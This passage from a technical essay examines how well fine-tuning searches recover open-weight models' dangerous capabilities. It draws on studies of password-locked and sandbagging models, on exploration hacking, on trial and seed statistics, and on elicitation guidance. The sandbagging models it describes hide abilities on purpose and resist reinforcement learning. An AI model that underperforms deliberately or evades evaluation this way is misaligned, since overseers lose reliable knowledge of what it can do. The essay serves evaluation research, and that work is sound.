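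The review improved the training data and the evaluations, but it offers little reassurance that the hyperparameters were well tuned. Hyperparameters that worked on o4-mini might have needed adjusting for gpt-oss. SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned model don't settle this either, because if it was badly trained, their results would also underestimate what gpt-oss can do.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

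At least one developer besides OpenAI is now known to have reported an adversarial fine-tuning test of a frontier open-weight model. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and planned to release the weights of a smaller version only after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company adversarially fine-tuned variants of both models and hired outside testers, including FAR.AI to test for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allow. Where safeguards were the issue, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

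Developers still have no agreed way to run or report these tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rigorous worst-case estimation as an unsolved problem. Casper and colleagues add that existing toolkits don't fully deal with sensitivity to hyperparameters and nobody yet knows which attack configurations an assessor needs to run.

Other developers still rate the risk of the model as they trained it. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Reflection AI rates the risk of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning that it adds no material risk compared with similar open models. The capability tests behind these ratings involved no adversarial fine-tuning, although Reflection recommends Beam as a base for other people's fine-tuning.

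In biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models without fine-tuning any of them. This is more even-handed than OpenAI's comparison, but it supports a claim about marginal risk after release only if fine-tuning would raise all the models' scores by similar amounts. That is doubtful when some models refuse much more than others. Beam refused 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other 12 models refused 36% or less.

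Reflection counts these refusals as evidence for its biology rating, along with a trial in which 20 novices planned a dangerous laboratory task with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and one person earned most of the Kimi group's points. If refusals contributed to Beam's low score, fine-tuning could remove that part of its apparent safety. Reflection knows how to run a tuning search, since its report has an appendix on how it chose the peak learning rate for Beam's own training.

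## Testing a fine-tuning method on models whose hidden ability is known

OpenAI's supervised runs on gpt-oss produced no gain, and outsiders can't tell whether the model had no further ability to bring out or the runs were badly set up. Laboratory scientists deal with this kind of doubt with a positive control, a sample that will test positive if the test works. The equivalent for fine-tuning is a model that hides an ability its makers know it has. If an assessor's method fails to bring out that ability, the method is at fault.

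A control also puts a number on under-elicitation, which is rarely possible because nobody knows an ordinary model's true maximum. If the model scores L while hiding its ability, T at its known best and F after fine-tuning, the share recovered is:

R = (F − L) / (T − L)

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of maths problems while hiding its ability and 70% otherwise. A fine-tuning run that raises the score to 45% has recovered half of the hidden ability, and the assessor knows that 25 points are still missing.

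### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built controls of this kind by fine-tuning a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs as badly as Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. Most of the prompts without the right password contained a wrong one, presumably so that the model wouldn't treat any odd piece of text as the password.

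The team locked models on coding, maths, critiquing faulty code, and MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that preceded MMLU-Pro. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, with problems they had not used for the locking. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Demonstrations from one branch of maths also unlocked the other branches, even when each branch had its own password.

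Poor demonstrations limited the score no matter how many the team used. After training on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell well short of their known best. On code criticism, training on good reference answers still left a large gap, which closed when the team used demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

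### One demonstration, hundreds of passes

These results make fine-tuning sound effortless, but the appendix describes a good deal of training. Greenblatt and colleagues trained all the weights with an optimiser called Lion, at a learning rate of 0.0000015 for the long-answer tasks and a tenth of that for MMLU. For k demonstrations, where k was below 256, they tried three lengths:

epochs = 256/k, 512/k or 1,024/k

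They kept the training length with the highest average test score over three seeds. Training on a single demonstration therefore took at least 256 passes over the same text. An assessor who had read that one demonstration is enough, but kept to the conventional three epochs, would have taken only three steps. As with Adam, the learning rate roughly limits how far each step can move a weight, so three steps could move it by about 0.0000045 at most, compared with 0.00038 over 256 steps. The shorter run would probably have recovered very little of the hidden ability.

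The team reports no search over learning rates for supervised training. It used the same rates to unlock the models as to lock them, so it already knew that those rates could change the models' behaviour. An assessor testing an unfamiliar model does not know in advance which rates can do this.

### Reinforcement learning with too little to reward

Sometimes an assessor can recognise a good answer but has none to train the model on. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this case with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including expert iteration. In each round of expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems and the team trained it on 64 of the answers, taking correct ones first and filling any remaining places at random. A model that gets 10% of the problems right produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the 64 places, but one that gets 1% right produces only about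 six and so trains mostly on wrong answers.

In the experiments, expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability on coding and code criticism. It did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which can hardly do maths, and it failed on models locked to produce random text.

The choice of algorithm and settings mattered more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. The team found PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, difficult to get working. For DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, they tried three learning rates and kept the best, because they could not easily predict how sensitive DPO would be to the learning rate. Briefly training the model on mediocre answers first, with supervised learning, often made the later reinforcement learning faster. But the best time to stop this supervised training was earlier than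 its validation score suggested, so an assessor who tuned each stage separately would have overtrained the first.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when a model avoids the good answers that the training needs to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained "locked" versions of Qwen3-14B that avoid good answers on chosen tasks. On a coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases and the locked one about 20%. Reinforcement learning with three sets of hyperparameters improved a strongly locked version only slightly, although it doubled or tripled the score of a weakly locked one. Supervised training on good solutions from a smaller model then restored the strongly locked version's performance in about 100 steps.

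Jang and colleagues say the same reinforcement learning should also succeed on an unlocked model, or on the locked model in a context where it isn't hiding anything. Without that check, a flat score could mean the training set-up was broken. They deliberately trained their models to resist, so their result is weak evidence of how often ordinary models do so. It does suggest that an assessor who gets no gain from reinforcement learning should try supervised training before concluding that the ability is absent.

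Supervised training and reinforcement learning can also work better together than apart. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, when only weaker models were available as teachers. When the teacher was much weaker, supervised training alone left some of the ability hidden, and reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to exploit the grading. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning recovered the full performance.

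### Harder locks and a false ceiling

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ways of recovering models' hidden abilities. Some of the models had only a password lock, and others also had circuit breaking, as in the Deep Ignorance comparison. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code.

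*The Elicitation Game* also found that activation steering, which alters the model's internal numbers as it runs, did not work. Le and colleagues showed that the result depended on the steering method. Earlier attempts had added a fixed amount to the internal signal, whereas Le and colleagues set the signal to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. They recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models of their own, and 99%, 94% and 44% on three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released.

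In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the signal had moved about 61% of the way to its honest value, then rose sharply. They tested this only with direct edits. But if fine-tuning has to cross a similar threshold, a run that falls slightly short could score the same as one that changed nothing, and the assessor would have no sign that a higher learning rate or a longer run was worth trying.

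The most realistic test so far is a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a model with 8 billion weights. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of each task recovered all of the two models' hidden ability. The table gives the percentage of questions or challenges solved.

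| Model and task | Locked | With password | Locked model after fine-tuning | Original Llama after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Cedar, code completion | 44 | 48 | 53 | 50 |
| Cedar, science questions | 37 | 45 | 54 | 55 |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 31 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 28 | 41 | 64 | 63 |

Oak's row shows that the password score can be lower than the true ceiling. A run that raised Oak to 41% would have matched the password score, giving an R of 100%, but would still have fallen more than 20 points short of the ceiling. The original Llama's score after the same fine-tuning is a better reference, and both sandbaggers finished within four points of it or above it. That reference is limited too, because a training method that teaches poorly will keep scores low for both the locked and the unlocked model.

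Taylor and colleagues trained each model for 64 epochs and tested it at five points along the way. They set each model's learning rate by hand so that the model learned to answer the demonstration question correctly about halfway through. This rule is useful because testers can apply it without knowing the ceiling. They used a rate of 0.0004 for Cedar and Oak but 0.00012 for the original Llama. Hand-tuned rates are only rough evidence, but these fit the DETER result that altering a model can change the best learning rate for fine-tuning it.

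Training the same models to comply with harmful requests failed to recover their hidden abilities. The researchers used about 4,000 examples, at three learning rates during the contest and at lower ones afterwards. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on the hidden abilities generally got worse, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is doing its best. Earlier studies had recovered abilities in this way, but often with training data much closer to the test.

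Training on a task other than the one being tested also failed for Oak. A demonstration of a reasoning puzzle did not raise its capture-the-flag score, although a demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's by 17 points. During the contest, the testers ran out of time to train on capture-the-flag and missed Oak's hidden ability. One capture-the-flag demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 36 points.

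### Whether tuning matters for hidden abilities

These experiments give some reason to think that hyperparameters seldom matter. A single demonstration was repeatedly enough to recover the hidden ability, and Taylor and colleagues needed only a simple rule to choose the learning rate. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still far fewer than even a rank-1 adapter usually has, recovered 95%.

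This view is mostly right for abilities that a model already has. An assessor with good demonstrations of the right task, and enough passes over them, probably doesn't need forty trials. But the successful experiments did involve some tuning, mainly of the length of training. The 95% is also a share of the gain from full fine-tuning, so if full fine-tuning was poorly tuned, 95% of its gain could still be well below the model's maximum.

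Password locks may also be unusually easy to break. On two of the four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues raised the locked model's score slightly by training it on a few of the weak model's bad answers, which can't have taught it the right ones. In a toy experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added by fine-tuning. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports trouble building trained sandbaggers that survive even weak interventions. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to unlock than theirs.

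Elicitation failures can be hard to overcome even in models without a password lock. Chapman (2024) argues in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* that a model's score after fine-tuning with one prompt format isn't a useful upper bound on its performance when the same information is laid out differently. Redwood Research adds that a model might do a task better by some non-human method than by imitating human demonstrations. Experiments on password-locked models don't test for either problem if the assessor uses the same format throughout and the hidden skill consists of giving human-like answers.

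### A control for teaching new skills

The larger limitation is that eliciting a skill differs from creating one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation* (2026) argues that training which stays close to the original model mainly changes how often the model uses behaviour it can already produce. New ability has to come from sources such as new information, search or tools. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model hiding an ability and a model lacking it can score identically before training, so the assessor may not know which kind of training the model needs.

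*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a hidden behaviour by training a small random fraction of a model's weights and comparing how well it learns the behaviour with how well similar control models do. A model that learns unusually well from such limited training was probably already hiding the behaviour.

A training set-up that can't unlock a password-locked model is plainly inadequate, and the check takes little enough effort that assessors could reasonably be required to pass it (see "What counts as a reasonable tuning search for an assessor"). But a set-up that passes may still be too weak to teach a model a subject it lacks, such as the biology missing from the Deep Ignorance models. To test for this, an assessor could teach the model invented facts, much as Zheng and colleagues did with anonymised map data, and then ask about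 them in new words. The training text contains every answer, so the assessor knows that a perfect score is possible in principle. If the model scores 40% but would score 80% with another learning rate or a higher rank, the assessor can find that out without training it on a dangerous subject.

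## How many trials and seeds a search needs

A positive control can show that a training set-up works, but an assessor testing a new model still has to decide how many configurations to try and how many times to repeat them. Probability theory gives rough estimates of both numbers, and of how much too high the best of many scores is likely to be.

### The chance of finding a good configuration

Suppose a share p of the search space is good enough, meaning that training with those settings brings the score close to its maximum. One random trial misses that share with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one trial lands in it is:

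1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, 40 trials succeed 87% of the time and 59 trials 95% of the time.

| Good share of the space | 3 trials | 10 trials | 40 trials | Trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 33% | 299 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 87% | 59 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% | 29 |
| 17% (one sixth) | 42% | 84% | Over 99% | 17 |

The last row could describe a search over the learning rate alone. If the good rates span about a threefold range (half a decade) and the assessor draws rates uniformly on a logarithmic scale from a thousandfold range (three decades), p is one sixth. Three random trials then miss the good range 58% of the time, and ten miss it 16% of the time. These widths are realistic, since Lee and colleagues found that on Gemma only a threefold range of rates came within a point of the peak, and TamperBench draws its rates from three decades. On Qwen the good range was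 18-fold, so three random trials would miss it only about 20% of the time.

Each additional setting that has to be right lowers p, the chance that a single trial works. Suppose an attack needs a learning rate from the best sixth of the range, a warm-up from the longer half of its range and one of three prompt formats. If these requirements are independent, p is 1/36, and 40 trials have a 68% chance of finding a working combination. If the search instead keeps warm-up fixed at a short value, p is zero and extra trials don't help.

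Assessors seldom know p in advance, but some measurements exist from ordinary training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small language models from scratch with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million weights and 28.1% for models with 134 million. At those shares, a 95% chance of success takes 37 trials for the smaller models and 10 for the larger ones. The trend is encouraging for tuning large models, but a safeguard that resists fine-tuning could easily lower the share again.

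The value of p also depends on how close to the maximum the assessor wants to get. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found that near the best settings, the expected shortfall in the score grows roughly with the square of the distance from them. If γ is the number of hyperparameters that really matter, the share of configurations whose expected score is within d of the best is then proportional to:

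d^(γ/2)

An assessor who wants to be within one point of the maximum, rather than within two, needs about twice as many trials with two such hyperparameters and about four times as many with four.

The coverage formula also helps interpret a search that found nothing. If good settings filled 7.2% of the space, 40 random trials would miss all of them only 5% of the time. A failed search of 40 trials is therefore fairly strong evidence against a good region larger than about 7% of the space, and weak evidence against a smaller one. An attacker who runs 300 trials would probably find a good region that fills 1% of the space.

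### Random search against a grid

For the learning rate alone, a grid of evenly spaced values works better than random search. Six rates spaced half a decade apart can cover three decades with at least one rate in any half-decade band, whereas six random rates would miss a given band a third of the time.

Grids waste trials when the search includes settings that hardly matter. Suppose an assessor tries every combination of three learning rates, three ranks and three batch sizes, 27 trials in all, and only the learning rate has much effect. The grid tests just three rates, nine times each. If those rates are a decade apart, a half-decade band of good rates falls between them about half the time. Twenty-seven random trials test 27 different rates and miss the band less than 1% of the time.

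*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) demonstrated this advantage by tuning seven hyperparameters of small neural networks on eight image-classification datasets. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. Only one to four of the hyperparameters mattered much on any one dataset. The learning rate was always among them, but the others varied by dataset, so no single grid would have been efficient for all eight.

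When Bergstra and Bengio widened the search to include several ways of preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, random search needed more trials to beat the grid consistently, 32 in all. With 64 or more, it found better results than the narrower search had. On a harder problem with 32 hyperparameters, random search matched an expert's mix of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets, beat it on one and did worse on two.

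In a simulation, a Sobol sequence gave slightly better coverage than random search. It spaces the trials more evenly but still gives each one a different value of every setting. Bayesian search, which TamperBench uses, may reach good settings sooner, but the coverage formula doesn't apply to it because its trials depend on one another.

### The best of several seeds

An assessor can also repeat one configuration with different seeds. If F(x) is the probability that a single run scores x or less, the probability that all k runs do so is F(x)ᵏ. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this to derive the expected score of the best run:

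E[best of k] = ∫ x · k f(x) F(x)^(k−1) dx

Here f is the probability density of a single run's score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral equals μ + eₖσ, where eₖ depends only on the number of runs.

| Runs, k | eₖ | Expected lead of the best run over the mean, if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
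| 40 | 2.16 | 4.3 |

If an assessor reports the mean of five seeds, the score will be 2.3 points below what an attacker could expect from keeping the best of five. Adding more seeds soon helps less, and going from 10 runs to 40 adds only 1.2 points. On an ordinary model, those 30 extra runs would usually be more useful for testing other learning rates.

The normal distribution seems to approximate the scores from retraining a configuration well when its settings are reasonable. In the 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues chose eight configurations of an image classifier, from the best to the worst, and retrained each one 128 times. The scores were close to normal for all but the worst configuration, and the better configurations had about the same spread.

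Attacks on hardened models may behave differently. A run against TAR may either break the model or recover most of the score. If so, the coverage formula is the better guide, with p as the share of seeds that succeed. If one seed in five works, there is a 51% chance that three seeds all fail and a 33% chance that five do. The assessor needs 14 seeds for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 5.7 points.

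Comparing two models or two defences takes even more seeds, because the difference in their means has to stand out from the noise in both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used LoRA to make a model with 35 billion weights reason in Greek, estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

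### When the best score is too high

Because each trial is scored on a limited set of questions, the highest of many scores is likely to overestimate that trial's true performance. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

Suppose 40 fine-tuned models all have a true accuracy of 35%, and an assessor tests each one on the 868 questions in the Deep Ignorance test. Each score then has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will be about 2.16 standard errors, or 3.5 points, too high.

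The errors are rarely independent, because models fine-tuned from the same original tend to fail the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores together and doesn't affect which one wins. If s is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two trials, the inflation for n equally good models is:

eₙ × s × √(1 − ρ)

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured the correlation in one family of fine-tuned Qwen models. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample, and 0.92 when they instead treated the subjects in one of the two benchmarks as the random sample. For the 40 models in the example, a correlation of 0.46 gives an inflation of about 2.6 points, and 0.92 gives about 1.0 point. The inflation shrinks further when the trials differ in true ability,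 because only those near the top have a chance of getting the highest score.

Estimates from real benchmarks are similar in size. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top score among 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, was 0.9 points too high at 79.2%. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

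Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied searches over prompts, without fine-tuning, on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score averaged 0.2 to 1.8 points higher when they chose and scored it on the same questions than when they chose it on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Part of that gap may be a real difference in prompt quality, because choosing on only half of the questions is less likely to find the best prompt.

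For a safety assessor, an error of one or two points is usually less serious than missing a good learning rate. The smaller error could still matter if a model is close to a danger threshold, or if the assessor is ranking defences whose scores differ by only a few points.

### Fresh questions and new seeds

The remedy is to choose the best trial using one set of questions and report its score on another. If the assessor uses half of the 868 questions to choose the trial, the other half gives an unbiased estimate of that model's ability, because those questions didn't affect the choice. The estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 1.6, so it helps to have many questions.

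Rerunning the winning configuration with new seeds shows whether the settings are good or the run was lucky. Suppose the winner scores 44% on the questions used to select it and 41% on fresh ones, and five new runs average 39% on the fresh questions. The drop from 44% to 41% is probably due to luck with the selection questions. An attacker who kept the original model would have a model that scores about 41%, while an attacker who retrained once with the same settings and a new seed could expect about 39%.

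For a worst-case estimate, the best seed is the right one to report, provided that its lead holds on fresh questions. Some researchers treat reporting the best seed as a fault in itself, and that criticism is fair when a paper claims that a method typically performs that well. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much the practice raises scores on 1,965 datasets, using random forests, an older kind of classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of five seeds beat the average by 0.012, and the best of 100 beat it by 0.026.

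Retesting on fresh seeds can reverse the ranking of two search methods. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used random search and CMA-ES, a method that learns from earlier trials, to find reward functions for training AI agents. CMA-ES had the higher top score, 0.707 to 0.610. On fresh seeds, its three finalists dropped by 0.10 to 0.18 and the three random-search finalists rose, which put random search ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. The researchers attribute the drop partly to selecting finalists using only three seeds per task. That can't explain why the random-search finalists rose, and the researchers suspect that the two sets of seeds also differed in difficulty.

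Even a careful split of the questions doesn't give the best trial's exact true score. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no unbiased estimator of this maximum exists. The highest score on the selection questions tends to be too high. The chosen trial's score on fresh questions tends to fall below the true maximum, because the assessor may have picked a trial that was only second or third best.

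### Seed noise and question noise

A score can be imprecise even when different seeds give nearly the same result. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three runs of one fine-tuning method scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0% on the same trivia questions, and warns that the spread is not a confidence interval. If the test had 1,000 questions, for example, the standard error from the choice of questions alone would be 1.6 points, while the scores from those runs differ by at most 0.2 points.

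When an assessor averages k seeds on one set of questions, the two kinds of noise combine roughly as follows:

standard error = √(σ²/k + s²)

Let σ be the spread between seeds and s the standard error from the questions. With σ at 2 points, s at 1.6 and five seeds, the total standard error is 1.8 points. Using 20 seeds lowers it only to 1.7, while using four times as many questions lowers it to 1.2. If more questions are available, adding them also takes less compute than adding seeds, because the assessor can test models that are already trained.

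The balance is different when results vary widely between seeds, as they did for TAR, or when a search runs each configuration only once. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) warns that settings chosen on very few seeds often do poorly on new ones. Testing on more questions would not reveal this problem.

### Curves of expected best score

A best score on its own doesn't show how hard it was to find. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. After B random trials, an assessor can estimate what a smaller search of n trials would have found, without any more training:

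expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the scores v that occurred. One P is the share of the B trials that scored at most v, and the other is the share that scored less than v. For example, four trials might score 10, 20, 30 and 60.

| Trials, n | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 45.9 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 49.8 | 60.0 |

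The original formula is equivalent to drawing n scores with replacement, so a sample of four can contain one trial twice and leave out the best. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average. Their unbiased version uses only samples in which every trial is different. They also found that 95% intervals made by resampling the trials, the usual method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for the best of 20.

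Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next. In simulated comparisons of two text classifiers, it more often led to the wrong choice, so they still recommend the original estimate. That is a good reason to use the original for comparing defences. For a worst-case estimate, where underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, the unbiased version seems better.

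Which of two models has the higher expected score can depend on the number of trials. In the 2019 paper, a simple classifier had a higher expected score than a neural network in searches of up to about ten trials, but a lower one in longer searches. Similarly, a defended model could look safer than the undefended model after ten trials but no safer after fifty.

If the curve is still rising at the last trial, the search probably stopped too early. With the unbiased estimate, the rise over the final trial is:

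(best score − second-best score) / B

Leaving out one of B trials at random lowers the best score only if that trial is the sole winner, which has a probability of 1/B. If the top two scores in four trials are 60 and 30, the estimated rise in the expected best score from three trials to four is (60 − 30)/4 = 7.5 points. A winner far ahead of every other trial suggests that good settings are rare and that better ones may remain undiscovered. The assessor should then run more trials before treating a low score as evidence of safety.

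A flat curve is less informative than a rising one. If an assessor doubles a random search from 40 trials to 80, there is a 50% chance of a new best score, ties aside, because the best of the 80 is equally likely to be in either half. A flat curve suggests only that the improvement would be small. It also covers only the settings the search varied.

Chance can also make a search's results misleading. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same results and got opposite answers about whether one model ever overtook another. They developed reliable confidence bands for the best result from a given number of trials. To put an upper limit on the best of k trials at 80% confidence, an assessor needs about 6.25 × k trials. An assessor who runs 40 trials can therefore limit only what an attacker would find in about six, and would need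 about 250 to do the same for an attacker who runs 40.

The 2025 method needs fewer trials because it assumes the quadratic shape described earlier. Lourie and colleagues could use 48 trials to extend the bands beyond 48. They tested the method on a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, all without safeguards. A model trained to resist particular attacks may not have such a smooth surface, so running more trials would give stronger evidence about it than extrapolating the curve.

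## What counts as a reasonable tuning search for an assessor

Another trial might always raise the score, so someone has to decide when a search is good enough to support a release decision. Official guidance mostly leaves this to the assessor. Some of it calls for fine-tuning and plenty of computing power, but neither the European Union's code for AI developers nor the guidelines of the evaluation organisation METR gives a number of trials or a range of learning rates.

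### What official and expert texts ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, carries the most legal weight. Developers who sign it commit to "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation when they evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and to minimising under-elicitation. Fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods, alongside prompt engineering and better tools. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also stress-test their safeguards, for instance with fine-tuning attacks. Signing is optional, because developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

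Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as engineers to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Its glossary's examples of good practice include keeping test data out of training and repeating evaluations under different conditions. A well-designed tuning search would meet these standards, but five runs at a single bad learning rate arguably would too, because the Code doesn't specify that the learning rate is one of the conditions to vary.

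METR (2024) wrote its example guidelines mainly for tests of autonomous abilities. It says assessors should do "at least basic" fine-tuning and use whichever version of the model scores highest. They work on a set of development tasks, fixing the most important causes of failure, and may stop once they have dealt with the top five, even if new ones keep appearing. They then score the model on separate test tasks. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, and suggests using a password-locked model as a further check. The guidelines don't cover learning rates, and METR calls them informed guesses and says it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

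For tuning, the most useful part of METR's guidelines is the declaration at the end, where assessors state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. An assessor who has tried only one learning rate could hardly say this in good faith. Ideally, another team then tries to improve the score.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers much of the same material. The institute's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and record both positive and negative results. They also consider how much skill, knowledge and computing power different attackers have. But none of the techniques listed (better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and software that guides the model through a task) changes the model's weights.

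Expert advice differs on how important fine-tuning is. The checklist in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* includes training on similar tasks only as a "bonus". *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever possible, and training against refusals if good demonstrations aren't available. The second position is clearly better for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them too. Training against refusals is a doubtful fallback, though, because it failed on the sandbagging models in the UK contest. Newer guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluators, covers third-party elicitation experiments. A framework text published by METR (2025) and keyed to the EU Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation.

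Developers' own reports give less detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had published with the Code's requirements. OpenAI mentioned custom post-training for GPT-5 without specifying which evaluations used it, and Anthropic mentioned versions of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing. The institute found no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Casper and colleagues looked at ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found tampering tests only for gpt-oss.

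| Text | Fine-tuning | Tuning | Compute or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One of several suggested methods | Left open | Enough for long runs and repeats; about 20 business days |
| METR | At least basic | Use the best-scoring version | Left open |
| UK AISI | Not among the listed techniques | Left open | Consider what attackers have |
| Casper and colleagues | Necessary for open-weight models | Named as an unsolved problem | Testing every attack costs too much |

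### Three ways to set the budget

An assessor can try to match the attacker, search until the best score stops rising, or run a fixed number of trials.

Matching the attacker's tuning search fits the purpose of the test best, since the assessor stands in for the attacker. An assessor who has clearly outdone every plausible attacker can stop, even if a better configuration exists.

The attacker is hard to describe. The European Commission's Code describes outsiders who try to steal a model's weights as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such figure for people who misuse a model. A budget also doesn't determine the number of trials, because runs vary in length. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour), $10,000 buys more than 30,000 runs as short as TamperBench's, but only about 70 as long as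 the attacks on the Deep Ignorance models.

The comparison with attackers also goes out of date. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test when fine-tuning methods improve, and restrict access if the new result shows more dangerous capability. An open-weight developer has to allow for future methods before release, presumably by adding a safety margin to the score.

An assessor who searches until the score stops rising doesn't have to guess what attackers would do, and puts more effort into models that are hard to tune. But the score may level off because the search has been unlucky, so an assessor who stops after ten trials without improvement will often stop too early. A developer who hopes for a low score also has a motive to stop early. Writing down the stopping rule in advance guards against deliberate early stopping, but an unlucky search can still end too early.

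A fixed number of trials, such as TamperBench's 40, makes models easier to compare and gives outsiders something to check. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. But a developer can also game a fixed test by training the model to resist exactly the settings in the search. And 40 trials can be enough to search an ordinary model thoroughly but too few for a hardened model on which few settings work.

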